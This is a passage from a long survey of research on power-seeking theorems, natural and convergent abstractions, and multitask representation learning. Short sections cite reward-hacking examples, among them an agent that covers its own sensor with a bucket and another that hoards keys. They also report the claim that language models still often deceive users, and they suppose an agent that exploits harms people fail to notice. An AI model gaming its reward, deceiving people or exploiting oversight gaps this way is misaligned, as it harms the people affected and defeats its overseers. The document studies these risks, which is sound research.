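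The tendency to leave less to chance is only slight, and it requires what Gallow calls a *grand-world* decision, in which the outcomes include which act the agent chose. An agent might then prefer a mug it won by looking at colours to the same mug won by looking at shapes. We can add this to the card game by splitting each of the four prizes in two, according to which summary the agent recorded. If an agent wants only one of these eight outcomes, colour is better for four of the possible goals and shape for the other four. But if the outcomes have utilities from 1 to 8 in random order, and winning nothing is still worth 0, colour is better for about 74% of goals and shape for about 25%. So colour can still have an advantage when agents care how they won, but this depends on the kind of goal.

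Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. Similarly, a concept can be useful to an agent that has it without being worth the effort of learning. The four-step game can't represent this difference because it lets agents choose their encoders without any effort.

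In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow defended the choice of distribution as the most natural one available and asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who claims that most goals favour power, or anything else. But Gallow's distribution also starts from a list of possible outcomes, so it doesn't settle how many mugs to count.

### Ignorance about goals

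In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) justifies symmetry by our ignorance of an agent's goals. If we know nothing about them, we have no reason to think the agent values one outcome more than another. Tarsney also requires that a random agent's goals can fall in any region of the space of possible goals, and that the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

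One of Tarsney's definitions of power matches the retargetability test, applied to what an agent can attain from a given situation. Tarsney proves that if situation A passes this test against situation B, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. An information structure also gives an agent a set of attainable distributions, so the result applies directly to choosing what information to keep.

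A random agent need not be *more* likely to choose A, even if A offers extra options. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Situation A, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Situation A, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's only distribution into A's first option. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B, and an agent that prefers outcome 2 chooses A, so half of all random agents choose each situation. A's second option still raises its average value. If the utilities are 1, 2 and 3 in random order, B is worth 2 on average and A about 2.11. paulom's measure, average value, therefore ranks A higher even though equal numbers of agents choose A and B.

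Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first situation, because it gets an outcome it likes with probability 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. The choice between recording shape and separating one kind of card from the other three shows the same pattern.

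Tarsney argues that free information is a convergent goal, meaning one that helps with a wide range of other goals, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The argument resembles the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem and doesn't depend on symmetry. But it is about gaining information, while an agent with limited memory has to give up some information to keep the rest. Tarsney expects convergence to be most useful for prediction when agents have a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. The closest equivalent for information is having a separate signal for every state, in which case agents no longer have to choose what to keep.

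### Rewards and goals

Turner's view of the power-seeking theorems has changed. Turner now regards optimal policies as a distraction for alignment research, and thinks the 2021 paper made a serious mistake by treating a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. During training, a reward strengthens some of the network's computations that led to it, but the network need not come to value the reward or whatever the developers meant to reward.

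If this is right, swapping the rewards for two prizes during training may not swap the prizes in the agent's goals. This objection applies less to Turner and Tadepalli's result, which doesn't require agents to be optimal and covers any parameter that steers a decision procedure. Turner thinks their paper still makes the same mistake, but less severely. To apply its theorem to trained agents, researchers still have to show that changing the reward retargets what training produces.

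More recently, Turner has argued that nobody can derive these tendencies from the world alone. The world determines which plans will work and what they require, but which plan an agent follows depends on how it chooses. The same is true of abstractions. The card game determines which prizes an agent can secure by recording colour, but the number of agents that record colour also depends on what the agents are like.

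### Doing without equal weights

A defender of the theorems can first answer these criticisms by requiring less symmetry, since exchanging prizes 1 and 4 is enough for colour to pass the test in the original game. The weights can also be unequal. In that game, each goal that favours shape has three partners that favour colour, and no two goals share a partner. Colour therefore suits at least half of all agents as long as no goal that favours shape is more likely than its three partners combined. With a thousand partners for each goal, the weights could be very uneven without changing the result.

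With five mug sizes, we might permit exchanges among the sizes and among the colour prizes, but not between the two groups. We then no longer have to say how popular mugs are, because a distribution is symmetric under these exchanges whether a quarter of agents want a mug or five eighths do. But neither summary passes the test against the other, because no permitted exchange turns a mug into a colour prize. To get a result, we have to justify exchanging a mug for something else, and that requires information about what agents want.

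Comparing summaries by dominance doesn't require weighting the goals, because no goal favours the dominated summary. In the card game, colour dominates the crosswise groups whether or not we list the mug sizes separately.

Dominance still depends on the list of outcomes. In the betting shop, temperature and rain signals are equally good for every goal because the only outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it. Suppose the prize comes with a ticket that names the winning bet, and some agents want only tickets for bets on temperature. These agents win every time with temperature signals but only half the time with rain signals, so the two are no longer equally good for every goal. If the outcomes also recorded the weather and the agent's action in every case, dominance would reduce to Blackwell's original order.

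### The goals that training produces

The best solution would be to replace the symmetric distribution over goals with the actual one. For a trained system, this means the range of goals its training might produce. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews several cases in which the result was not what the designers wanted. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

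These differences affect what information is worth keeping. The first agent has little use for knowing which plants are dry, and the second needs to know where the keys are even after it has enough to open every chest. But both agents' goals closely resemble the intended one, and neither was drawn at random from an orbit.

Thorstad expects large errors of this kind to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. Thorstad also notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction as people do, but weaker evidence about which goals would guide a model through a long task.

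A preference for simplicity could also make some relabelled goals much more likely than others. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If wanting any mug and wanging each of the three colour prizes take equally long to describe, these four goals can each have a weight of 1. Wanting one particular size out of five takes about 2.3 extra bits, so each of those goals has a weight of 1/5. Together, the five size goals weigh as much as wanting any mug, so the total is 3 for colour and 2 for shape. With 300 sizes, each size goal has a weight of 1/300 and the totals are the same, so splitting the mug into more outcomes no longer increases shape's advantage.

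But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the goals. If the language has a short word for each size, the five specific goals could each have a weight of 1, and shape would lead by 6 to 3. A strong preference for simplicity can also outweigh many copies. If a goal that favours shape has a thousand partners that favour colour, but each partner takes ten more bits to describe, the partners together weigh slightly less than the one goal. A neural network's design and training data take the place of the language, so researchers can at least test which goals a given kind of network learns most easily.

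Training could also make agents agree, even without symmetry. If developers train all their systems to want mugs, the systems will all record shape. A researcher who compared only these systems might conclude that shape was the natural abstraction, even though an agent trained to want one of the other prizes would still record colour.

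## 2024–2026: Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Systems trained to want the same thing may agree on a summary for that reason alone. Similarly, people and machines may share the concept of an apple or of pressure because of how the world is, or simply because they are similar to each other. In two online discussions in 2024, Wentworth defended the view that shared concepts are mostly due to how the world is.

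### Pressure and the single particle

In one of these discussions, another researcher argued that pressure is a useful summary of a gas only because people care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it, since the particle could be almost anywhere at any given pressure. Wentworth replied that collisions soon make the position unpredictable, so even this agent can't predict it any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Agents also can't choose freely what to track, because their observations are too imprecise to include exact positions. They can only decide what else to discard.

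The researcher used this reply to argue that abstractions depend on the observer. If limited observations single out pressure, an observer with different senses may arrive at different summaries, a point Wentworth accepted.

The researcher then asked why Wentworth still hoped to find human concepts inside an AI system, since the system might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles" and concepts suited to it. Wentworth replied that the AI systems that matter most will have general intelligence. If the players of a board game learn how to win only late in the game, they do best to start by gathering resources, information and tools that would help with many possible winning conditions. An agent suited to such games learns widely useful concepts and can pick up new ones when it needs them. Wentworth expected that people could understand the squiggles too, once they focused on them.

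The researcher added that agents can also extend their senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras to see infrared light. The two eventually agreed that agents who keep doing this should become able to track much the same things. But an agent doesn't keep everything it can track. In the four-step game, the coat agent and the umbrella agent both see the whole state but keep different information. A commenter added that an unfamiliar concept may rest on many others that a limited agent has no time to learn. The gas example doesn't show this problem because a gas has one good summary, with no useful levels in between.

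### Cameras, a tarantula and a pixel game

Alfred Harwood's 2024 post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared abstractions come almost entirely from similarities between agents. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have almost no contact with the outside world, won't have the concept of a laptop. A tarantula won't have the concept of Bulgaria. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can exclude these cases by requiring agents to have similar senses, environments and processing power.

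Harwood's last example keeps all of these the same and varies only the goal. Two systems play a game on a 6 by 6 board where each square is black or white. Both can see the whole board, move a cursor and flip the colour of the square under it. Their programs must be short, so they can't store a separate instruction for every square. System A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the 4 by 4 centre. Harwood expects A to divide the board into halves and B to divide it into rim and centre.

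These two divisions share no information. The rim contains 20 of the 36 squares, including 10 of the 18 in each half, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. If B knew only the half, it could score at most 20, by making every square white, and it could do that without knowing anything about position.

However, the starting colours are random, and only the systems' goals connect one square with another. A commenter argued that the halves, the rim and the centre belong to the goals, not to the environment. If both systems played on the same board, A would have to predict B's moves, so it would need the concepts of rim and centre too.

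Harwood also discusses honeybees, which dance to tell each other where to find flowers. People have learned to read the dance, so defenders might reply that humans can share the bees' concepts. But Harwood points out that learning it took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees, which is not what "converge naturally" suggests.

In the comments, Wentworth agreed that agents need to share most of their environment. Agents with very different senses can still converge, but they have to be more capable first. Another reader gave the example of Tadoma, in which deafblind people follow speech with a hand on the speaker's face. Wentworth also said that agents don't need similar goals or constraints, and that finding no convergence between agents that differ in these would be among the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the goals must reward fairly general abilities,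 and the agents must acquire them. Weaker agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, but these should still come from a discrete set, so agents that used a continuum of slightly different concepts would also be evidence against the hypothesis.

Wentworth claims that reasoning which is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions. The claim allows for other ways of thinking. An agent could simulate every particle, which would be accurate but take an enormous amount of computation. It could also use a summary that takes little computation but doesn't fit the world, and make mistakes.

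The condition about general abilities makes this claim hard to test. If two systems fail to converge, a defender can always say that one of them wasn't capable enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure capability separately, for example by success on unfamiliar tasks, before comparing the systems' concepts.

Harwood's position is hard to test for the opposite reason. For any proposed abstraction, Harwood offers to design a system that lacks it. Such a system is probably always possible, since every way of dividing up the states is best for some goal, but the hypothesis is about a wide variety of agents, not all agents. Harwood reports a better test that a colleague suggested, which is to measure how different two goals must be before they lead to very different abstractions. If only extremely different goals do, the abstractions are natural in a useful sense. Harwood knew of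 no work that had tried this.

### What agents with different senses can share

In the preference model of *Natural Abstraction*, an agent with limited senses can use only garblings of what it perceives. This gives the part of the dispute about senses an exact answer. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the maps from states of the world to what each of two agents perceives. They can both use an information structure φ exactly when it is a garbling of both:

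φ = γ₁ρ₁ = γ₂ρ₂

for some maps γ₁ and γ₂, possibly random.

Suppose a room may or may not be on fire, its light may be on or off, and coffee may or may not be brewing, which gives eight states. One agent can only see, so it perceives the fire and the light. The other can only smell, so it perceives the fire and the coffee. A shared summary has to treat two states alike if either agent can't tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The seeing agent can't tell whether coffee is brewing, and the smelling agent can't tell whether the light is on, so the four states with a fire form one group and the four without form another. The agents can share only the distinction between fire and no fire. If all eight states are equally likely, each agent perceives two bits of information, and they can share one.

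When one agent perceives everything another does and more, they can share whatever the more limited agent perceives. Harwood's cameras are an example if the black-and-white picture can be computed from the colour one.

To agree, the agents must also prefer a summary they can share. Two agents with k signals each can agree without loss exactly when some structure with at most k signals meets two conditions:

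- It is a garbling of what each agent perceives.
- For each agent's goal, it is worth as much as the best k-signal garbling of what that agent perceives.

With two signals, the agents in the room agree if both only want to escape a fire. If the seeing agent only wants to know whether it can read, it records the light instead.

*Blackwell redundancy* measures how much information two sources share. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, defines it as the greatest mutual information in any structure that is a garbling of every source. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) describes it as the most information an agent can have without doing better on any decision problem than it could with any single source. But Bertschinger and Rauh proved that two noisy sources need not have a single shared summary that dominates all the others,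 so which shared summary is best may depend on the agents' goals.

Agents with the same information structure may also receive different signals. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and two thermometers are each wrong on 10% of days, independently. They have the same information structure, so their Blackwell redundancy is all the information either one gives, about 0.53 bits. Yet they give different readings on 18% of days. Kolchinsky acknowledges that the measure may describe the channels and not the signals.

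In this model, an instrument such as a thermal camera gives the agent a finer ρ. If the smelling agent gets a light meter, it can share any summary that the seeing agent can use. Better instruments can therefore remove disagreements that come from different senses, but not those that come from different goals and scarce signals.

### Abstractions that converge like body shapes

The May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest alternative, based on convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) and dolphins had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. On this view, learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments,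 but can arrive at different ones when their architecture, training or optimisation changes.

Some of these pressures are almost universal. Computation always uses resources, so short descriptions, such as an apple's position and momentum, are useful. The post predicts that aliens would share arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects with us because they are subject to the same physics. If they also lived at the scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, they would probably have concepts like liquids, containers and tools. According to the post, they would share concepts such as chairs, money and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

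The main evidence comes from image classifiers. An almost invisible change to an image can make a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent. The changes that fool these classifiers make sense to people. The change that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the white of the cloud as snow. The change that turns an elephant into a dinosaur makes the elephant green and adds spikes.

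Photographs alone therefore don't determine which abstractions a classifier learns. But the requirement that made the classifiers more like people may come from the world. An animal that walks towards an elephant sees it at many sizes, so it has a reason to recognise the elephant at every size.

Some readers doubted that the two hypotheses were different. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* said that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon. Another thought the important question was how many pressures learners must share to converge. If accurate prediction and efficient use of time and memory are enough, convergence should extend to very unfamiliar minds. If learners also need similar architectures, convergence tells us much less about unfamiliar minds.

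Other readers argued about whether concepts are clusters of similar things. Clusters depend on how we measure similarity. For example, two almost black shades, one slightly red and the other slightly blue, contain similar amounts of red, green and blue light but are far apart in hue. A defender of natural abstractions replied that the theory uses information instead of distance. If two groups of dots come from different sources, any reversible distortion of the picture preserves the information the dots carry about their sources, even if nobody can see the groups anymore. But a learner with limited computation may be unable to undo the distortion, just as people cannot undo it by eye.

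If learners with very different architectures and training still agreed on abstractions under strong optimisation, that would count against the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Its supporters would need to say in advance which pressures matter, because otherwise they could attribute any agreement to shared pressures and any disagreement to different ones.

One commenter suggested a test that trains one learner on another's yes-or-no labels for some of the data, then compares their answers on the rest. With 20 new examples, there are about a million possible sets of answers, so close agreement would be very unlikely by chance. Repeating the test with different architectures would show whether the agreement depends on the architecture.

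### The world through human instruments

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg (2026) argues that today's AI systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments record it. Cameras capture the light that people can see, and people decide what to photograph. Texts describe many of the same things. Neural networks also share tendencies, such as a preference for simple solutions. It is therefore not surprising that image models and language models learn similar concepts of a car. Stakenborg doubts that adding more kinds of data would change this, because satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed for their own purposes.

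Stakenborg also argues that physics doesn't provide a single natural description of the world. Even the entropy of a gas depends on how finely we divide its possible states into cells. Theories of different scales also don't always fit together smoothly. For example, ray theory predicts infinite brightness where light focuses into bright curves, and extracting the pattern of light there from wave theory takes special mathematical methods. Systems trained only on simulations of quantum physics or on data about galaxies might therefore develop concepts that don't translate into ours.

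The argument from entropy doesn't weaken Wentworth's gas example much. For a fixed number of atoms, halving the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every large-scale state. It doesn't change the energy, the volume or the number of atoms, which are the quantities that last in that example.

The argument from data is stronger. If neural networks learned from human data, finding human concepts inside them is weak evidence about minds in general. Different networks' representations also match only partly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the representations of more powerful models are more similar in which items are close neighbours, but not in their overall arrangement.

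A commenter reported experiments that complicate Stakenborg's explanation. The commenter trained a model on which items occur near each other in a sequence. Nothing the model learned transferred to new texts when it could memorise its training texts, but when there was too much text to memorise, it learned concepts that also applied to novels it had never seen. Shuffling the order of the text removed 95% of the signal, and the same approach worked on gene-expression data. These results suggest that structure in the data matters, and that limited capacity can force a model to find it. But they don't show that the models trained on text and on gene-expression data share any concepts.

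A more direct test of Stakenborg's view would compare systems trained on data from very different scales and instruments. If a system that had seen only galaxies had many detailed concepts in common with one trained on photographs, shared human data could not explain the overlap. If capable systems with access to the same environment developed concepts that nobody could translate, that would count against Wentworth's view.

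### Human values

Whether agents share the concept of human values matters more for alignment than whether they share the concept of pressure. Many agents that live among people have a reason to learn what people value, whatever their own goals, but an agent that never deals with people lacks that reason. A butcher with religious Jewish customers needs the concept of a kosher animal, though one commenter doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally develop it. Similarly, system A needs the concepts of rim and centre when it shares a board with system B.

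The researchers davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated a stronger claim in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). davidad thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models grasped what it means to be good, and that they no longer merely mirror human values. In davidad's view, the most efficient way for a model to become good at strategy involves learning almost all human concepts and making them more coherent. davidad cites experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Good behaviour may generalise in the same way.

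davidad agrees that models still often deceive their users. But in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), davidad describes some of them as already "in basin", meaning that further reflection would more likely than not make them beneficial.

Alfour thinks neither people nor language models have found a natural abstraction of good. Models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks. Alfour also distrusts impressions from long conversations with models, because they change how people think. If morality were like computing integrals, Alfour would expect a standard definition, whole classes of solved problems and a known set of methods. davidad replied that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined the integral, and suggested that property rights and the rule of law might be similar early successes.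 Alfour answered that rights come with so many exceptions that we clearly don't understand them.

They also discussed what would count as progress. Alfour would be impressed by reliable solutions to coordination problems, widely accepted answers to questions such as abortion and euthanasia, and an account of morality that makes sense to most moral experts. davidad predicts that much of the confusion about morality will have dissolved by 2032.

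Even if that happens, it won't show that agents unlike people would reach the same answers. A reader of the May 2026 post pointed out that moral instincts probably evolved because people live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might have a different concept of good. Language models can't settle the question either, since they learned from human writing.

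An agent that only needs to predict people may also learn something slightly different from what they value. Suppose ten of 100 possible acts are harmful, but people notice the harm in only eight. With two signals, an agent that wants to avoid complaints should separate those eight acts from the other 92. An agent that wants to avoid harm should separate all ten from the other 90. The two agents differ only on the two acts whose harm goes unnoticed.

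The convergent abstraction post raises the same worry about AI systems whose concept of good matches ours in most but not all cases. Strong optimisation could exploit the remaining differences. If the two unnoticed acts brought some other benefit, the agent that only wants to avoid complaints would have a reason to choose them.

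## 2023–2026: Experiments on learners with many tasks

A learner that serves several goals with one summary must compromise, and compromises can be more alike than the preferences behind them. In the card game with four prizes, for example, where the prizes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in random order, a learner with one goal does best to record shape in 25% of cases. If it instead draws five goals at random and writes its signal before it knows which of them it will face, shape is best in only about 2.5% of cases, and with ten goals in about 0.5%. Colour is best in nearly all the other cases.

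Pooling goals doesn't help in every world. Suppose two learners face the card with 1,000 features and a prize for each, and each learner has nine goals that each concern one feature. About 92% of the time, the learners have no feature in common, so their best two-signal summaries share no information. Experiments on neural networks can show what learners keep when their tasks do overlap, though most of these experiments give the learner plenty of room to store information.

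### Five hidden quantities

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, built inputs from five hidden quantities, comparable to the colour or shape of a berry. One network scrambled the five numbers into a pattern of activity with about 190 dimensions. A second network received only this pattern and learned to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about whether a random weighted sum of the five quantities was above zero.

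To see what the second network had learned, Johnston and Fusi froze it and examined the layer just before its answers. They fitted a linear readout to this layer using half of the possible inputs, then tested it on the other half. If the readout still works there, the network lays out the hidden quantities in the same way across both halves. In one test the readout learned to answer a new yes-or-no question, and in the other it estimated the value of a hidden quantity. The second test is stricter because the network never received these values in training. It is scored by r², which is 1 for perfect estimates.

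Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each number of tasks. They also tried three harder kinds of training:

| Training | Tasks needed for over 90% correct on a new question | Tasks needed for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every question, with yes and no about equally common | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each question covers only part of the range | 14 | 14 |
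| One answer revealed per example | 11 | 14 |

With a single task, the network's activity collapsed to roughly one dimension, the answer itself. With ten tasks, a simple classifier could learn a new question from the network's activity almost as quickly as from the five quantities. The number of tasks matters because the answers to many linear questions about five quantities vary in only about five dimensions, and training strengthens the part of the network's activity that varies in the same way as the answers.

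The result depends on the kind of question. Johnston and Fusi also divided the range of each quantity into two or three parts, which gives 32 or 243 cells, and assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell at random. Networks trained only on these random questions did not recover the five quantities. Such questions resemble the odd goals that prevent agreement in the bare four-step game, because the answer to one helps little with another. But networks that learned 15 linear questions together with more than 45 random ones still recovered the five quantities clearly. So a minority of related goals can shape a representation, because the unrelated goals don't push it in any common direction.

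The hidden quantities emerged even when every layer was as wide as the scrambled input, so a network could have passed everything on unchanged. The tasks mainly changed the form in which the network stored the information, which the four-step game doesn't represent. The results are better evidence that training converges on a useful layout than that scarce signals force agents to keep the same information.

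The method also worked on pictures of chairs and simple shapes. It worked with reinforcement learning too, though some tasks then failed to train. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) had already found, on synthetic data, that sharing a network between tasks seems to help it separate the underlying factors.

### Distances from a boundary

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for learners that gather noisy evidence over time. The learner receives repeated noisy measurements of a hidden point. For each of several boundaries, it reports the probability that the point lies on one side. If these probabilities are correct and there are at least as many independent boundaries as dimensions, the learner's internal state must contain the best estimate of where the point is.

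Each probability reveals a distance. If a boundary consists of the points x with c · x = b, where c has length 1, and the learner reports probability p after t measurements with noise σ, then its estimate μ satisfies

c · μ − b = (σ/√t) · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With σ = 0.2 and 20 measurements, σ/√t is about 0.045. A learner that is 84% sure the point lies to the right of one line and 98% sure it lies above another must place it about 0.045 to the right of the first and 0.09 above the second.

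The theorem requires noise because without it every correct probability is 0 or 1, which shows which side of a task's boundary a point is on but not how far it is from the boundary. Networks trained without noise did not form a continuous map of the points. Adding noise also reduced the number of tasks required. Networks trained on 3 tasks with more noise recovered the points about as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less noise.

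In the main experiment, the points had two dimensions and recurrent networks answered 24 questions at once. A linear readout fitted to three quarters of the plane and tested on the remaining quarter had a median r² of 0.96. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did very well with only two questions. With more dimensions, all networks did badly when there were fewer questions than dimensions. Once there were as many questions as dimensions, transformers recovered the points almost perfectly, while recurrent networks often improved more gradually.

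The timing of the goal also matters. Vafidis and colleagues trained another network on two questions but told it each time which one it would have to answer. The network developed a separate one-dimensional memory for each question, and the two coordinates could not be read from its activity. This network corresponds to an agent in the four-step game that knows its goal before it writes the signal and so has no reason to keep information that only its other goals would need.

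People and animals usually do one task at a time, so this seriously limits the result. Vafidis and colleagues reply that the theorem requires only competence at many tasks, however the learner acquired it, and suggest that brain circuits for older tasks keep influencing the shared representation. They also trained the network on batches of linear questions alternating with batches of questions about the product of two coordinates. The network still formed a map, with an r² of 0.94 on unseen regions, but each batch still contained many questions.

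Like the theorems that recover a world model from a general agent, these results concern learners with enough capacity to represent everything their tasks require. The researchers also chose the hidden quantities first and then defined the tasks in terms of them. Vafidis and colleagues point out that a richer set of tasks could have required finer quantities. A coarser representation that merges several factors may suit some problems better.

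### One representation for every reward

In one reinforcement learning method, capacity is an explicit setting, the number d. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced *forward-backward representations* for agents that explore first and learn what to pursue later. The backward part, B, uses d numbers to describe each destination, which is a pair of a state and an action. The forward part, F, uses another d numbers to describe the future that follows from the agent's current state, action and policy. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives an estimate of how often the agent will reach the destination, with later visits counting for less.

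When the agent receives a reward function r, it computes

z = average of r(s, a) · B(s, a)

over the states and actions in its training data. In each state s it then takes the action a with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z, which estimates the total future reward. It needs no further planning.

The agent's knowledge of its goal has to fit into the d numbers in z, so it may be unable to tell two goals apart. It sees the whole state when it acts, unlike in the four-step game, where the bottleneck limits what the agent remembers about the state.

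Suppose an agent visits four rooms equally often while it explores, and d is 1. Let B be 1 for the two northern rooms and −1 for the two southern ones. A reward of 1 in the north-west room gives z = 1/4, and so does a reward of 1 in the north-east room. The agent heads north in both cases, but can't aim for the room with the reward. If the reward is 1 in the north-west room and −1 in the north-east room, z is 0, and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. Changing these rewards to 1,000 and −1,000 leaves z at 0 but makes the possible loss a thousand times larger.

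In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that a representation that is exact for every reward needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. A maze with 100 squares and 4 actions therefore needs at least 400. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In a continuous environment, no finite number of dimensions is enough.

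Restricting the rewards greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. Touati and Ollivier argue theoretically that four numbers are enough for navigation on a two-dimensional grid. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions worked well for reaching chosen positions in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image. In a small maze with 25 dimensions, however, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the representation blurred neighbouring squares. With 75 dimensions, the estimated values were much sharper.

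Touati and Ollivier expect a small representation to favour rewards that vary smoothly across space, since the approximation gives priority to patterns that persist over many steps. Rewards that depend on fine local detail therefore suffer most. This resembles Wentworth's argument that the information worth keeping is what still matters far away. Here, the environment's dynamics help to select which information is kept, before the agent has any particular reward.

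But training still depends on a choice of goals. The algorithm trains on values of z drawn at random from a bell curve, and designers who know something about the likely rewards can use a different distribution. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free" because training still requires access to descriptions of tasks. Designers can also build B from only part of the state. For Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier used the player's position, so the agent could pursue any reward that depended only on position, but no others.

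Training adds further errors. F and the agent's policies depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails in this case. In an environment with only three states and three actions, the original method still mispredicted visits by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns about one fixed policy and then improves on it once. All its measured errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, but one improvement may not reach the best policy.

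On ten groups of simulated control tasks, the simpler version scored about 1.4 times as high as the original on average, with large differences between groups:

| Task group | Original method | Simpler version | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 645 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 378 |
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

In the cube tasks, the agent gets a reward only for reaching a particular arrangement. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such rewards are hard for these methods because each reward reduces to the B of a single goal. The method that scored 30 learns distances to goals explicitly.

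Some goals are not sums of rewards. For instance, an agent that aims to spread its behaviour evenly may need to choose randomly between two actions. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that the standard method can miss the best policy for such goals, even with an exact representation, and proposes a version that covers them.

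These experiments measure how well one agent performs across many goals. They do not test whether separately trained agents learn the same B. Two agents could perform equally well with different F and B, since applying the same rotation to both leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Similar networks and different decisions

Research on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis directly compares separately trained networks. Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024, attributing the growing similarity between networks to a shared statistical model of reality. They argued, in part, that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

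This argument works best when capacity is ample. An agent with only two signals for four kinds of weather must use them to separate hot from cold if it is always to choose the right coat. If it must also always be right about whether to take an umbrella, no division of the weather works, so there is no solution to converge on. The agent then has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how much each task matters.

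Vafidis and colleagues instead propose that networks converge because they learn similar tasks that together cover the underlying quantities. On this account, networks that learn different tasks could diverge even in the same world.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that powerful models match in close neighbours but not in overall arrangement. This doesn't refute the multitask theorem. Stretching a map in one direction changes its overall arrangement, but a linear readout can still recover every position.

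Even a close match between representations would not show that two agents base their decisions on the same information. Suppose two networks each represent every item with 101 independent numbers of equal variance, and the first 100 are the same in both. The squared distances between items then have a correlation of about 0.99 across the two networks. But if each network's decisions depend only on its last number, and those two numbers are unrelated, the decisions are unrelated too. A coat agent and an umbrella agent could have identical representations of the weather and use different parts of them to decide.

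Conversely, an agent can act like an ordinary agent but have unrecognisable internals, as Wentworth's encrypting agent does. To find out which features an agent's decisions depend on, researchers have to change one feature at a time and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Coarse states for changing goals

Other work starts from the goal and derives the coarse states from it. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. A *telic state* is a group of patterns that the agent ranks equally, within the limits of how finely it can discriminate. The agent can change its behaviour only by a limited amount in each step. Its set of telic states is *controllable* if it can reach all of them through a series of such steps.

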